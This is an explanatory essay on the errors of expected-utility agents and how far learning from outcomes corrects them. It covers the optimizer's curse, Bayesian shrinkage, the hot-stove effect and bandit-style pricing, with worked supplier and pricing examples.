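# Errors of agents that maximise expected utility, and whether learning from outcomes corrects them

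## The agent, its four kinds of error, and learning from outcomes

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a company or a piece of software. On the standard account, an agent that is unsure of the consequences should score each action by how good its possible results would be and how likely they are, then take the action with the highest score. Blaise Pascal used a version of this account in 1653 to argue for leading a pious life. Economists use it to explain why people buy insurance, philosophers treat it as a theory of practical rationality, and researchers in artificial intelligence use it to think about systems that pursue goals on their own.

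An agent can follow this procedure correctly and still choose badly if its inputs are wrong. It may rank its goals wrongly, use an incomplete model of the world, estimate the value of its options imprecisely, or misjudge a risk. It is far from obvious that the agent can correct all four errors by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting.

### Expected utility

A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain) for how likely the agent takes something to be. The probabilities of all the possibilities must add up to 1. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and the agent's utility function assigns a utility to every outcome. An agent that cares about strangers assigns higher utility to outcomes in which they are better off, so utility need not mean money or the agent's own comfort.

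The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes how to measure utilities with lotteries. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, Amsterdam least, and Bangkok in between. We assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, then offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If the traveller is indifferent when the lottery gives a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, so only the relative distances between utilities are meaningful.

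The expected utility of an action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility:

EU(action) = p₁ × u₁ + p₂ × u₂ + … + pₙ × uₙ

Suppose an agent buys stock for a shop. Every delivery from supplier A is worth 9. Supplier C is cheaper, so a clean delivery is worth 12, but a contaminated one makes customers ill and costs the shop 1,000. The agent believes that one in a thousand of C's deliveries is contaminated. It therefore values a delivery from C at 0.999 × 12 − 0.001 × 1,000, or about 11, and buys from C.

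| | C's delivery clean | C's delivery contaminated | Expected utility if the risk is 0.1% | Expected utility if the risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy from A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Buy from C | 12 | −1,000 | 10.99 | 1.88 |

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, points out that "expected" is a slightly misleading word. The figure of 10.99 for C is a weighted average, and no delivery from C is ever worth that amount. It is roughly what the shop would make per delivery over a very long run if the probabilities were right.

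### Why researchers model advanced AI this way

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives two reasons to expect AI agents to fit this account. First, competition selects against exploitable preferences. An agent that prefers juice to tea, coffee to juice, and tea to coffee will pay a little for each swap and end up with the tea it started with and less money. Second, reinforcement learning, the dominant technique for training AI agents, scores a system's actions with a numerical reward and so builds an objective into training.

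A more ambitious version of the exploitation argument uses a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that an agent behaves as if it maximised expected utility whenever its preferences between gambles meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two gambles (completeness), its preferences never run in a circle (transitivity), they do not flip abruptly when probabilities change slightly (continuity), and mixing two gambles with the same third one does not change which of the two it prefers (independence). If anyone who breaks a condition is open to a sure loss, and a sufficiently advanced AI would not leave itself open to one, it seems to follow that advanced AI will maximise expected utility.

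The argument fails in that form. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, sets it out in order to reject it. The first added claim is doubtful because nobody has found a sure-loss trap for agents that break continuity. The closest example is an agent that pays a penny to remove any risk of disaster, however tiny, which may be odd but doesn't guarantee a loss. The second added claim is doubtful too, because an inconsistency does no harm until somebody knows about it and can exploit it, whereas perfect consistency takes a great deal of computation. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, yet companies still function. Also, if a utility function may contain anything, then any behaviour maximises some utility function, so the conclusion gives us no predictions without an account of what the AI is likely to value. The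 argument can still support the weaker claim that agents face some pressure towards consistency, mostly where inconsistency would do them harm.

Measurements on language models are mixed. *Utility Engineering* (2025) compared the utility that models assign to a lottery with the weighted average of the utilities of its prizes, and found that the gap is smaller in larger models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences motivate a model to act. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94% of further choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a winning entry would fund either something the model ranked high or something it ranked low. A blind panel of language-model judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked cause 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable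 from chance, while entries written after the models were simply urged to do well won 77% of their comparisons. Writing quality is only one measure of motivation, but the result is a reason not to treat a model's consistent preferences as its goals.

The expected-utility agent is an idealisation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats it as one, noting that real actors maximise utility only approximately but still count as agents. The idealisation is useful because it separates what an agent wants from what it believes and from how well it calculates, which is necessary for sorting mistakes by their source.

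### Four ways to get the shop wrong

**Misjudged risk.** Suppose C's true contamination rate is 1%, not the 0.1% the agent assumes. A delivery from C is then worth about 1.9, and the agent gives up about 7 per delivery by buying from C. Its only mistake is that one probability; its goals and arithmetic are fine. Levine gives a similar example of a delivery drone whose goal is perfectly friendly but whose map mislabels a highway as the destination, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. C remains the better choice until its contamination rate reaches about 0.3%, so if the true rate were 0.25%, the agent would lose nothing by buying from C, even though its estimate would be wrong by a factor of two and a half.

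**Misranked goal.** Suppose a Supplier B delivers two-day-old vegetables within the hour. The shop's owner values fresh vegetables tomorrow at 9 and old ones now at 5. The agent's utility function swaps these values because whoever set it up rewarded speed. The agent therefore buys from B and loses 4 on every delivery by the owner's measure, even though all its forecasts about B come true. If the agent values speed only because it believes that fast delivery brings in customers, speed is an instrumental goal, and poor sales are evidence against that belief. If it values speed for itself, speed is a final goal, and no sales figure is evidence for or against it.

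**Incomplete model.** The agent can also order less stock. This saves 1 per delivery in storage and, by its estimate, loses 0.4 in sales on days when a shelf is empty, so the agent scores tight ordering at 9.6 against 9. But some customers who find an empty shelf never come back, which costs another 3 in later trade, so tight ordering is worth only 6.6. The agent leaves out this loss entirely because it has no hypothesis in which a shortage today changes demand next month. When trade falls, it will blame the weather or a new competitor.

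Every real agent leaves things out of the decision problems it solves. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, explains the distinction between a "grand world" decision problem, which specifies everything that might matter to the choice, and the coarser "small world" problems that people actually solve. She reports one view, James Joyce's, that working with the small problem is rational so far as the agent has good reason to believe that the large one would give the same answer. The shop agent fails this test and has no way of noticing, because the effect it left out of the problem is also missing from its reasons for believing that the answers would match.

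**Imprecise value estimate.** Finally, suppose the agent has the right goals, the right list of possibilities and no blind spot about risk, but only rough estimates of each supplier's value. A is truly worth 9 and a new Supplier D is worth 8, but the agent estimates 8.3 for A and 8.7 for D, so it buys from D and loses 1 per delivery. An agent that picks the highest of many estimates tends to pick one that is too high, so these errors don't simply average out. Decision analysts call this tendency the optimizer's curse.

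The boundaries between the errors are not sharp. An agent that has never heard of contamination could count as having an incomplete model or as putting the risk at zero. For learning, it matters most whether the agent has a hypothesis that new evidence could make more probable.

### Learning from outcomes

Outcome learning means changing beliefs, estimates or behaviour in response to the observed results of one's own past actions. For beliefs, the ideal method is Bayes' rule:

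P(hypothesis given evidence) = P(evidence given hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) ÷ P(evidence)

Suppose the shop agent is less certain, and gives a 90% probability to C's contamination rate being 0.1% and a 10% probability to its being 1%. The probability-weighted average risk is then 0.19%, C is worth about 10.1, and the agent still buys from C.

Suppose the delivery arrives contaminated. The probability of this was 0.01 under the 1% hypothesis and 0.001 under the 0.1% hypothesis. Multiplying each by the agent's prior probability for the hypothesis gives 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.0010 and 0.001 × 0.90 = 0.0009. These add up to 0.0019, the total probability of the evidence. The new probability of the 1% hypothesis is therefore 0.0010 ÷ 0.0019, or about 53%. The average risk rises to 0.57%, C's expected utility drops to about 6.2, and the agent switches to A.

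A clean delivery is much weaker evidence, since it was nearly certain under both hypotheses. The same calculation lowers the probability of the 1% hypothesis from 10% to 9.9%.

An agent can also learn without hypotheses, by keeping a running estimate of what each action is worth and moving it part of the way towards each new result. If the estimate for C is 11 and the agent moves it a tenth of the way each time, a clean delivery worth 12 raises it to 11.1 and a contaminated one lowers it to about −90. Reinforcement learning builds on this idea. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains that the algorithms do not need to know how the environment works. They estimate values from sampled transitions, each a record of a situation, the action taken, the reward received and the situation that followed.

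In both methods it is the beliefs or the estimates that change. The 12 and the −1,000 stay where they are.

### Error and bad luck

Learning from results is difficult because a good choice can have a bad result. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a doctor who recommends vaccinating an infant during a smallpox outbreak, knowing that the vaccine kills about one child in a million. The infant dies. The recommendation was right given what the doctor knew, even though it was wrong in hindsight. Similarly, in the shop example, buying from C is the correct choice if C's true risk is 0.1%, even though about one delivery in a thousand will poison somebody.

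A mistaken choice can also turn out well, and this happens much more often. If the true risk is 1%, buying from C is a serious mistake, but 99 times in 100 it brings in 12 where the correct choice would have brought in 9. Poker players use the term "resulting", pejoratively, for judging a play by how the hand turned out. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide that draws on the experience of transport officials, uses the term to warn managers against this habit, which is also common outside poker.

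Over many deliveries luck averages out, so a long enough record would show that C is a bad supplier, but it would not by itself show what is wrong with the agent. Suppose an observer knows that the true risk is 1% and sees the agent keep buying from C. The agent may think the risk is 0.1%. Or it may know the true risk but put the harm of poisoned customers at 100 instead of 1,000, in which case C is worth 10.9 to it and the purchase is rational given its utility function. Better information would correct the first error, but the second requires a different utility function, and the observer cannot tell from the purchases alone which error the agent has made. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) faces the same problem with language models. Different losses can explain the same decision if the probabilities also differ, so the study has to ask each model for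 its probabilities before it can infer the model's losses. Levine makes the general point that, without further assumptions, behaviour alone cannot reveal both an agent's goal and its model of the world, because many pairings of the two produce the same behaviour.

### From error to loss

If every value estimate is off by at most e, the option the agent picks in a single choice is at most 2e worse than the best one available. Suppose the agent picks D although A is better. D's estimate must have been at least as high as A's. D's true value is at most e below its estimate, and A's true value is at most e above its own, so D is at most 2e worse than A. The same bound holds if each utility is off by at most e. An expected utility is a weighted average whose weights add up to 1, so shifting every utility by at most e shifts the average by at most e.

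An error in a probability affects an option's value differently, because it is multiplied by the stakes. The shop agent's belief about contamination was off by only 0.9 percentage points, but the gap between a clean and a contaminated delivery is 1,012, so the value of C was off by 0.009 × 1,012, or about 9.1. The bound is also useful only to the extent that e is known. An agent with an incomplete model cannot work out its own e, because the effects it has left out are part of the error.

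Small errors can lead to much larger losses when an agent chooses repeatedly. Rawat reports a bound from Singh and Yee (1994) for an agent that chooses afresh at every step, using estimates of the value attainable from each situation that are wrong by at most e. The agent's loss can reach 2γe/(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ (gamma) is the weight of utility one step later relative to utility now. At γ = 0.99 that is 198 times e, because the agent can make a new mistake at each step and the losses add up.

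In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) calculate how much utility an agent loses through particular errors over an unlimited future. Their agent collects between 0 and 1 of utility at every step and discounts future utility by a factor of γ per step. With γ = 0.99, the most discounted utility it can collect is 100. They first prove the 2e bound for policies, which are whole courses of action. If the agent's estimate of every policy's value is within e of the true value in every situation, the agent does at most 2e worse than the best policy. They then examine how large e can get.

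If the utility function is off by at most ε (epsilon) at each step, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), and some agents lose that much. For ε = 0.01, the maximum loss is 2 out of 100. The paper also constructs a case in which random errors cause an average loss of a quarter of this maximum.

Errors in belief are far more dangerous than errors in utility. If the agent's probability for any event at the next step is off by at most ε, the bound becomes 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)). For ε = 0.01 this is 99.5 out of 100, and the true worst case is at least half of that. An error in utility distorts the value of one step at a time, whereas an error in belief can mean a 1% chance, at every step, that the world goes somewhere the agent did not foresee, and everything after that point may be lost.

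A wrong discount factor amounts to a misranked goal, since it can rank a small gain sooner above a larger one later. An agent that uses 0.9 where 0.99 is correct can lose about 87% of the maximum possible discounted utility. This happens when it chooses full utility for about seven steps and nothing afterwards, instead of nothing for seven steps and full utility from then on.

The paper is mainly about agents that can rewrite themselves. An agent that optimises perfectly but has wrong utilities, beliefs or discounting does not deteriorate, because it never makes a change that it calculates to be worse. However, an agent that optimises slightly imperfectly can deteriorate exponentially. Losses far in the future are heavily discounted, so a small tolerance for error now allows a huge loss later. With γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, after a little over 900 steps the bound allows the agent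 to lose everything it could have gained.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not suggest that every such agent would do so badly. They also assume that no human operator steps in to correct the agent. More importantly for learning, they fix the maximum size of each error in advance and apply it in every situation, however much the agent has already seen. Their bounds therefore describe how much worse an agent can do because of an error that experience has not removed.

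## Proofs about overvalued choices

The bounds at the end of the last section give the most harm that an error in a value estimate can do. The errors also don't cancel out on average, because the agent picks the option with the highest estimate, and a positive error makes an option more likely to be picked. Smith and Winkler proved in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that such an agent should expect to be disappointed even if all its estimates are unbiased.

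### Why the highest estimate is too high

Suppose an agent has several options, each with a true value μ (mu), which is the expected utility the agent would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. The agent has only an estimate, V, of each value. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's comparison between an estimate from a $50,000 consulting study and a true value that might cost millions to work out. An estimate is unbiased if repeating the study many times would give the true value on average.

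Call the option with the highest estimate "top" and the option with the highest true value "best". They may or may not be the same option. Ben-Haim gives a proof that fits on one line:

V(top) − μ(top) ≥ V(top) − μ(best) ≥ V(best) − μ(best)

The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than the best one, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than the one the agent chose. The best option is the same whatever the errors are, and its estimate is unbiased, so the right-hand side averages zero over the possible errors. The left-hand side, the agent's disappointment, must therefore average zero or more. It averages more than zero if errors have some chance of lifting another option's estimate above the best one's. The proof doesn't need the errors to be independent or to follow a bell curve.

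The simplest example has two options of equal value, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high in three of the four equally likely combinations. The agent picks the option with the higher estimate, so it overestimates its choice by 1 three times in four and underestimates it by 1 otherwise, for an average overestimate of 0.5. If the two errors are always the same, the average is zero. This can happen when the options share an assumption, as when two plans for developing an oil field rely on the same guess about how much oil is in the ground. If the errors are always opposite, the agent overestimates its choice by 1 every time.

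### How large the disappointment is

Smith and Winkler start with three options that are all truly worth 0. The estimates of their worth have independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. This overestimate grows in proportion to the errors, so if the standard deviation were 100, an agent that chose the option with the highest estimate would on average expect 85 more than it got.

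The average disappointment grows with the number of options, but at a diminishing rate. It is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. With 30 it is about 2, according to a textbook passage that Luke Muehlhauser quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011). An agent that compares more options therefore has more reason to distrust the estimated value of the one it chooses.

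Wider gaps between the options' true values reduce the disappointment, because errors are then less likely to change which option ranks highest. The figures that Smith and Winkler first published for this effect were wrong because of a simulation error, which Tim Nieman pointed out. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. The disappointment is larger than they first reported, and it shrinks more slowly as the gaps widen. With a gap of 1 between neighbouring options, it is 0.54, where the original paper had 0.22.

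| Gap between neighbouring options | Average disappointment (corrected) | Chance of picking the best option | Average value lost by picking a worse one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 66% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% | 0.16 |

The last column follows from the two sets of figures, but is not taken from the correction. Disappointment has two parts: the amount by which the top estimate exceeds the true value of the best option, and the amount by which that true value exceeds the true value of the option the agent chose. The wrong figures match only the first part. For a gap of 1, a direct calculation gives 0.32 for the second part, which is the difference between 0.54 and 0.22.

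### When over-optimism costs something

Disappointment is greatest in the top row of the table, but the agent there loses nothing, because all three options are equally good.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, make the same split for companies that test several versions of a product and launch the winner. In simulations, they compared methods for correcting the winner's estimate and found that none was best for every purpose. When the versions differed little, cross-fitting gave the least biased forecasts. It picks a winner with one part of the data and measures it with another. The uncorrected estimates were best for minimising losses, because only the choice of winner matters for that, and the uncorrected method uses all the data to make it. Correcting for bias can do harm because it makes the estimate noisier, and a company may then be unable to tell whether the winner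 beats its existing version.

The statistician Andrew Gelman takes a similar view in a blog post, also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), where he treats the curse as a problem with forecasts rather than decisions. He considers a decision tree in which chance first puts the agent in one of several situations, and the agent then picks between two actions. In each situation, the agent is right to take the action with the higher estimate. But if it averages those winning estimates to work out what the whole tree is worth, the result will tend to be too high, because an action is more likely to be picked when its value is overestimated.

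That is right for the choices inside the tree, but an agent often has to decide whether to enter the tree. Suppose the shop agent from the last section knows from long experience that Supplier A is worth 9. It also has an estimate for one new supplier, which is truly worth 8, with a typical error of 1. This estimate comes out above 9 about 16% of the time, and the agent then switches and loses 1 per delivery. If there are ten new suppliers, all truly worth 8, the highest estimate exceeds 9 about 82% of the time. The agent's estimates are as good as before, but it now makes the wrong choice in most cases because it looked at more alternatives. The curse does the most harm when an agent compares a familiar option with the best of many options whose values it can estimate only roughly.

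### Pulling estimates towards a prior

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". Before looking at the estimates, the agent writes down what it expects options of this kind to be worth and how much they vary. This is its prior. It then treats each estimate as noisy evidence and uses Bayes' rule to combine the two. If both the prior and the errors follow bell curves, the result is a weighted average:

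revised estimate = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean)

w = spread² ÷ (spread² + error²)

Here "spread" is the standard deviation of true values around the prior mean, and "error" is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. An exact estimate has a weight of 1 and doesn't change. As the error grows, the weight falls towards 0 and the estimate moves closer to the prior mean, an adjustment statisticians call shrinkage.

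Suppose the prior mean is 5 and the spread is 2. Option A has an estimate of 10 with an error of 5, and option B has an estimate of 8 with an error of 1.

- For A, w = 4 ÷ (4 + 25) = 0.14, so the revised estimate is 5 + 0.14 × 5, or 5.7.
- For B, w = 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8, so the revised estimate is 5 + 0.8 × 3, or 7.4.

The ranking reverses. An agent that relied on the raw figures would choose A and expect 10, but would get 5.7 on average when it could have had 7.4.

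The reversal happens only because A's estimate is much noisier than B's. If all the estimates are equally noisy and share a prior, shrinkage moves them towards the same point by the same proportion, so their order doesn't change. The remedy is therefore consistent with the finding that uncorrected estimates lose the least, because Berman and colleagues gave every version the same amount of noise. When noise is equal, the remedy lowers or raises the agent's expectations but changes its choice only if there is also an outside option to compare with. In the supplier example, if new suppliers average 8 with a spread of 0.5, the weight is 0.2, and a new supplier would need an estimate above 13 to displace A.

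The curse does not recur when the agent picks the option with the highest revised estimate. The original estimates are right on average for a given true value, whereas the revised ones are right on average for a given set of original estimates, which are all that the agent uses to choose. Knowing that an option came out on top therefore adds no information that its revised estimate hasn't already taken into account. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues at Meta, 2026) proves a version of this and adds an exception. If a company tests the same change repeatedly and counts only the tests that succeed, it needs a separate correction for the discarded failures.

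### Where the prior comes from

All of this assumes that the prior is roughly right. In the example with A and B, the order flips back if true values have a spread of more than about 5.9 instead of 2, or if the prior mean is above about 7.6 instead of 5. The mathematical guarantee doesn't protect against a bad prior, because it holds for any prior. It means only that the agent, judging by its own prior, does not expect to be disappointed. In the example with three options all worth 0, an agent whose prior has the correct mean of 0 but a spread of 2 gives each estimate a weight of 0.8. Its top revised estimate still averages 0.68, so most of the curse remains.

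Muehlhauser called the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward". Christian Smith, a former research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, disagrees in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), a post on the website Coverage Critic. Smith accepts that the solution may be excellent for an organisation with a long record of both estimates and measured results, but most charitable funders don't have such a record. Nobody has rigorously measured the impact of most programmes, and some causes are too new for anyone to have collected data. GiveWell's case for deworming, for example, depended on follow-ups to a single study, whose conditions were quite unlike those of the current programmes.

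Without data, some people treat all possibilities as equally likely, which Christian Smith thinks is sometimes sensible and sometimes terrible. Others use their gut feeling as the prior. Smith takes intuitions seriously but doubts that they have the form of a probability distribution, and thinks that calling the result a Bayesian adjustment makes it sound more precise than it is. Smith offers no alternative formula, but recommends favouring options that look good under several different models and funding work whose results will be visible.

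Critics replied that these suggestions do not escape the optimizer's curse. If an agent picks the option that looks good under the most models, luck has probably inflated that option's count too. They also pointed out that checking several models and gathering more information are good ideas for anyone who is uncertain, including a Bayesian. An agent that refuses to state a prior, they added, still has to rank its options somehow. One critic asked what "good prior" means in the complaint that good priors are hard to find.

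The replies show that giving up probabilities wouldn't solve the problem, but they don't supply the missing data. When two reasonable priors lead to different actions, as they can for A and B, the agent can't use Bayes' rule to choose between the priors. The dispute is about how often agents face this situation, which varies by field.

### Priors learned from data

Sometimes the estimates themselves contain enough information to correct for overvaluation. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post set a puzzle with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is correctly labelled 50. The other nine labels are each off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and they read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. All nine of these boxes hold 45 coins, so choosing the one marked 60 yields five fewer coins than choosing the first box.

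Even without an outside prior, an agent could have worked out that it should take the first box. The nine labels average 48.6 and vary only slightly more than the dice alone would make them, so the contents must be nearly the same in every box. Shrinking the 60 toward that average by the formula above gives about 49.4, just below 50. This is empirical Bayes, which takes the prior from a collection of similar cases. It works here because the agent knows how noisy the labels are and because the nine boxes are of one kind.

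Mudd and colleagues ran a larger test, using 167 experiments at Meta that the company had later repeated on fresh samples. They checked how well each method predicted the second result from the first. The raw estimates had an average error of 1.280 (in thousandths). Shrinking all of them towards zero, with a spread learned from earlier experiments, reduced the error to 1.121. Their own method, which shrinks extreme results less, reduced it to 1.012, about a fifth below the raw figure. The repeat results are noisy too, so no method could remove all of the remaining error.

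The gentler method shrinks extreme results less because a few product changes may have very large effects. Ordinary shrinkage assumes that effects follow a bell curve, in which very large ones hardly ever occur, so it treats a real breakthrough as a fluke. In simulations where large effects were common enough, ordinary shrinkage did worse than no correction at all. The gentler method gives about 6.1 for A and 7.3 for B, so B still ranks higher, but by a smaller margin.

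Ordinary shrinkage assumes that the precision of an estimate is unrelated to the true value. *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (2022) examines what happens when they are related. Suppose that poorly measured options like A are better on average, with a prior mean of 8 where well-measured ones have 5. A is then worth about 8.3, and the raw estimates correctly rank it first. An agent that used a single prior for all options would shrink A's estimate too far and choose a worse option. The paper proposes letting the prior depend on precision. In a test that selected neighbourhoods by how far children born there rise economically, this picked better neighbourhoods than the standard method, often by as much as that method had itself improved the selection.

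*Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* (2022) shows that, as data accumulate, the value lost through wrong selections shrinks faster than the errors in the individual estimates. Most wrong selections are between nearly equal options, so they lose little value. Earlier work reached more pessimistic conclusions because it counted every wrong selection as equally bad.

### Choosing what one can later confirm

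All these methods adjust the estimates and then pick the highest, whereas *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) changes how the choice is made. In the paper's setting, an organisation has data from assigning a treatment at random and wants a rule for who should get it in future. A computer can search through an enormous number of rules, so errors in the prediction model have very likely inflated the score of the rule with the highest predicted benefit. Testing that rule on fresh data will reveal the exaggeration, but the organisation may then be left with a rule that it cannot show to be better than the old one.

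Their method therefore looks for rules that do well on both the expected improvement and the expected z-score, which is the improvement divided by the typical error with which a later test would measure it. The method raises or lowers each person's existing probability of treatment in proportion to the expected effect on that person, divided by how noisy the data on that effect would be, so the probability changes little for people with noisy outcomes.

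Suppose two people would benefit equally from a treatment that each now has a 50% chance of getting, and one person's outcomes are ten times as noisy as the other's. Treating both for certain gives a z-score of about 2, close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. Treating the person with steadier outcomes for certain and leaving the other at about 50% gives a z-score of about 10, but only half the expected gain. Between these extremes, any increase in expected gain lowers the z-score. The method therefore lets the decision-maker give up some expected benefit to be able to confirm the rest, but it does not find larger improvements. The proofs also assume that the true averages and noise levels are known, whereas in practice a model has to estimate them and can be wrong.

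### What outcomes add

An agent that keeps a record of its forecasts and results can discover that it is too optimistic. If three options are equally good, estimates have errors of 1, and luck alone makes results vary by about 3, the agent needs roughly 50 decisions to clearly distinguish its average disappointment of 0.85 from chance. It also has to interpret the record correctly. A manager who sees project after project fall short may conclude that the analysts are inflating their figures, when the analysts are unbiased and the shortfall comes from choosing the project with the highest figure.

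An agent can easily correct for average optimism, but the correction does little to improve its choice. If past winners fell short of their estimates by an average of 1.5, the agent can subtract 1.5 from every candidate's estimate, but their order stays the same. The subtraction helps only when the agent compares a candidate with something whose value it already knows. To reorder the candidates, the agent needs a record showing that some kinds of option disappoint more than others, for instance new suppliers more than old ones. It can use such a record to set a prior for each kind and measure how noisy the estimates for that kind are, as the Bayesian remedy requires. But because the record describes groups of options, the agent still cannot use it to determine whether a particular estimate is inflated.

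To correct an estimate, the agent has to try the option. If the choice repeats, this corrects overvaluation fairly well. Of the ten new suppliers worth 8, one or two on average will have estimates above 9. The agent buys from the one with the highest estimate until its results bring the estimate down, then moves to the next, and returns to A when no estimate above 9 is left. By then it has paid for some inferior deliveries, but it no longer chooses an inferior supplier. An estimate that is too low stays uncorrected, because the agent has no reason to choose that option and so never sees its results.

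## Proofs about learning only from one's own choices

Since the 1970s, economists have proved that an agent can stay permanently wrong about options it doesn't choose, even if it reasons perfectly, has the truth among its hypotheses and experiments as much as is worthwhile. How much the agent loses as a result varies a good deal from case to case.

### The hot-stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, described a bias that comes from repeating what worked. They named it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

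Suppose that Supplier A's deliveries have a steady value, which we count as 0, and that the value of a new Supplier E's deliveries follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. E is better on average, but its first delivery has a 42% chance of coming out below 0. An agent that then goes back to A loses an average of 0.2 per delivery from then on and never finds out, because it learns nothing about E from A's deliveries. If E were worse than A by 0.2 on average, its first delivery would have the same 42% chance of coming out above 0, but the agent would then keep buying from E, and the later deliveries would correct its mistake.

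The agent can lower its risk of abandoning E by mistake if it waits for more deliveries before judging. The chance that E's average is below 0 falls to 26% after ten deliveries and 2% after a hundred. But if the agent checks the average after every delivery and leaves the first time it is below 0, it abandons E about 75% of the time, because each check is another point at which a bad run can end the trial.

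The bias is strongest against options whose outcomes vary most. If E's deliveries varied by only 0.1, the first delivery would fall below 0 just 2% of the time. An agent that learns from experience can therefore seem to dislike risk and novelty even if it doesn't. Denrell and March found that the bias weakens when agents learn slowly, imprecisely or forgetfully, but such agents also stay longer with options that really are bad.

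An agent can come to undervalue an option without dropping it altogether. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who samples an option twice, then ten more times if the average is positive but only once more if it is negative. The option's payoffs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The final average is below 0 for 59% of learners, and its mean across all learners is −0.14. This happens because ten more results shrink a first average of +1 to about 0.17, on average, whereas one more result shrinks a first average of −1 only to about −0.67.

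Bayes' rule takes sample size into account, and Denrell proves that the beliefs of learners who use it average out to the prior mean, so in that sense it removes the bias. But when both the prior and the results are normally distributed, more than half of the learners end up below that mean. Learners whose beliefs fall early collect little further evidence and mostly stay low, while those whose beliefs rise early collect a lot, and some of them come down.

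### Experimenting as much as it is worth

The hot-stove agent ignores the value of information. A better agent would also value E for what it might learn by choosing it. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) examines a seller who does this. A two-armed bandit is a pair of slot machines with unknown payout rates, and Rothschild treated each possible price as a machine. The seller discounts future profit and follows the best possible plan of experiments, but may still settle permanently on the wrong price.

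For example, a seller earns 0.5 per customer at its usual price. At a new price, it would earn 1 from each customer who buys, and either 60% or 40% of customers would buy. The seller thinks the two rates are equally likely and has a discount factor of 0.9 per customer.

Let q be the seller's probability for the 60% rate. Trying the new price once costs 0.1 − 0.2q in expected profit. At best, a single customer would reveal the true rate, and with probability q the seller would then earn an extra 0.1 per customer. That prospect is worth 0.9q today. When q is below 1/11, the cost exceeds even this upper bound on the benefit, so an optimal seller returns to its usual price. It learns nothing about the new price at that price, so q never changes again.

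If the seller starts from even odds, q falls below 1/11 once refusals outnumber sales by six. If the true rate is 60%, the probability that this ever happens is (2/3)⁶, or about 9%. The optimal seller therefore has at least about a 9% chance of permanently abandoning the better price. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same argument gives a chance of at least 0.8%. A more patient seller makes the mistake less often, but at any discount factor below 1, a long enough run of refusals would cause it.

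### A price that reveals nothing

With only a few prices to choose from, the seller stops learning because it stops using one of them. A seller that can choose any price in a range can also get stuck at a price where it learns nothing from its sales. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) describes a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is right, but not which. On the flatter curve, the chance of a sale at price p is 0.8 − 0.3p. On the steeper one, it is 1.4 − 0.9p. The best price is 1.33 for the flatter curve and 0.78 for the steeper one. At a price of 1, both curves give a 50% chance of a sale, so the seller can't learn which curve is right from whether a customer buys.

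The seller in their model is myopic, meaning that it always charges the price that maximises expected profit from the next customer. When it puts a probability of two-thirds on the flatter curve, that price is 1, and learning ends. Harrison and colleagues proved that when the demand curves are straight lines, the seller's belief can approach two-thirds but never cross it. A seller that starts at 50% therefore always ends up at two-thirds if it faces the flatter curve, and does so half the time if it faces the steeper one. At a price of 1, it then loses about 6% of the attainable profit on every customer if the flatter curve is the true one, and about 8% if the steeper curve is.

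The seller can fix this simply, either by refusing to charge any price close to 1 or by charging a test price whenever its belief comes close to two-thirds. Either method keeps the total loss below a fixed limit, however many customers arrive. In simulations with 2,000 customers, the best version of the second method lost about as much as the profit from four customers. A seller stuck at a price of 1 throughout would lose the profit from at least 125.

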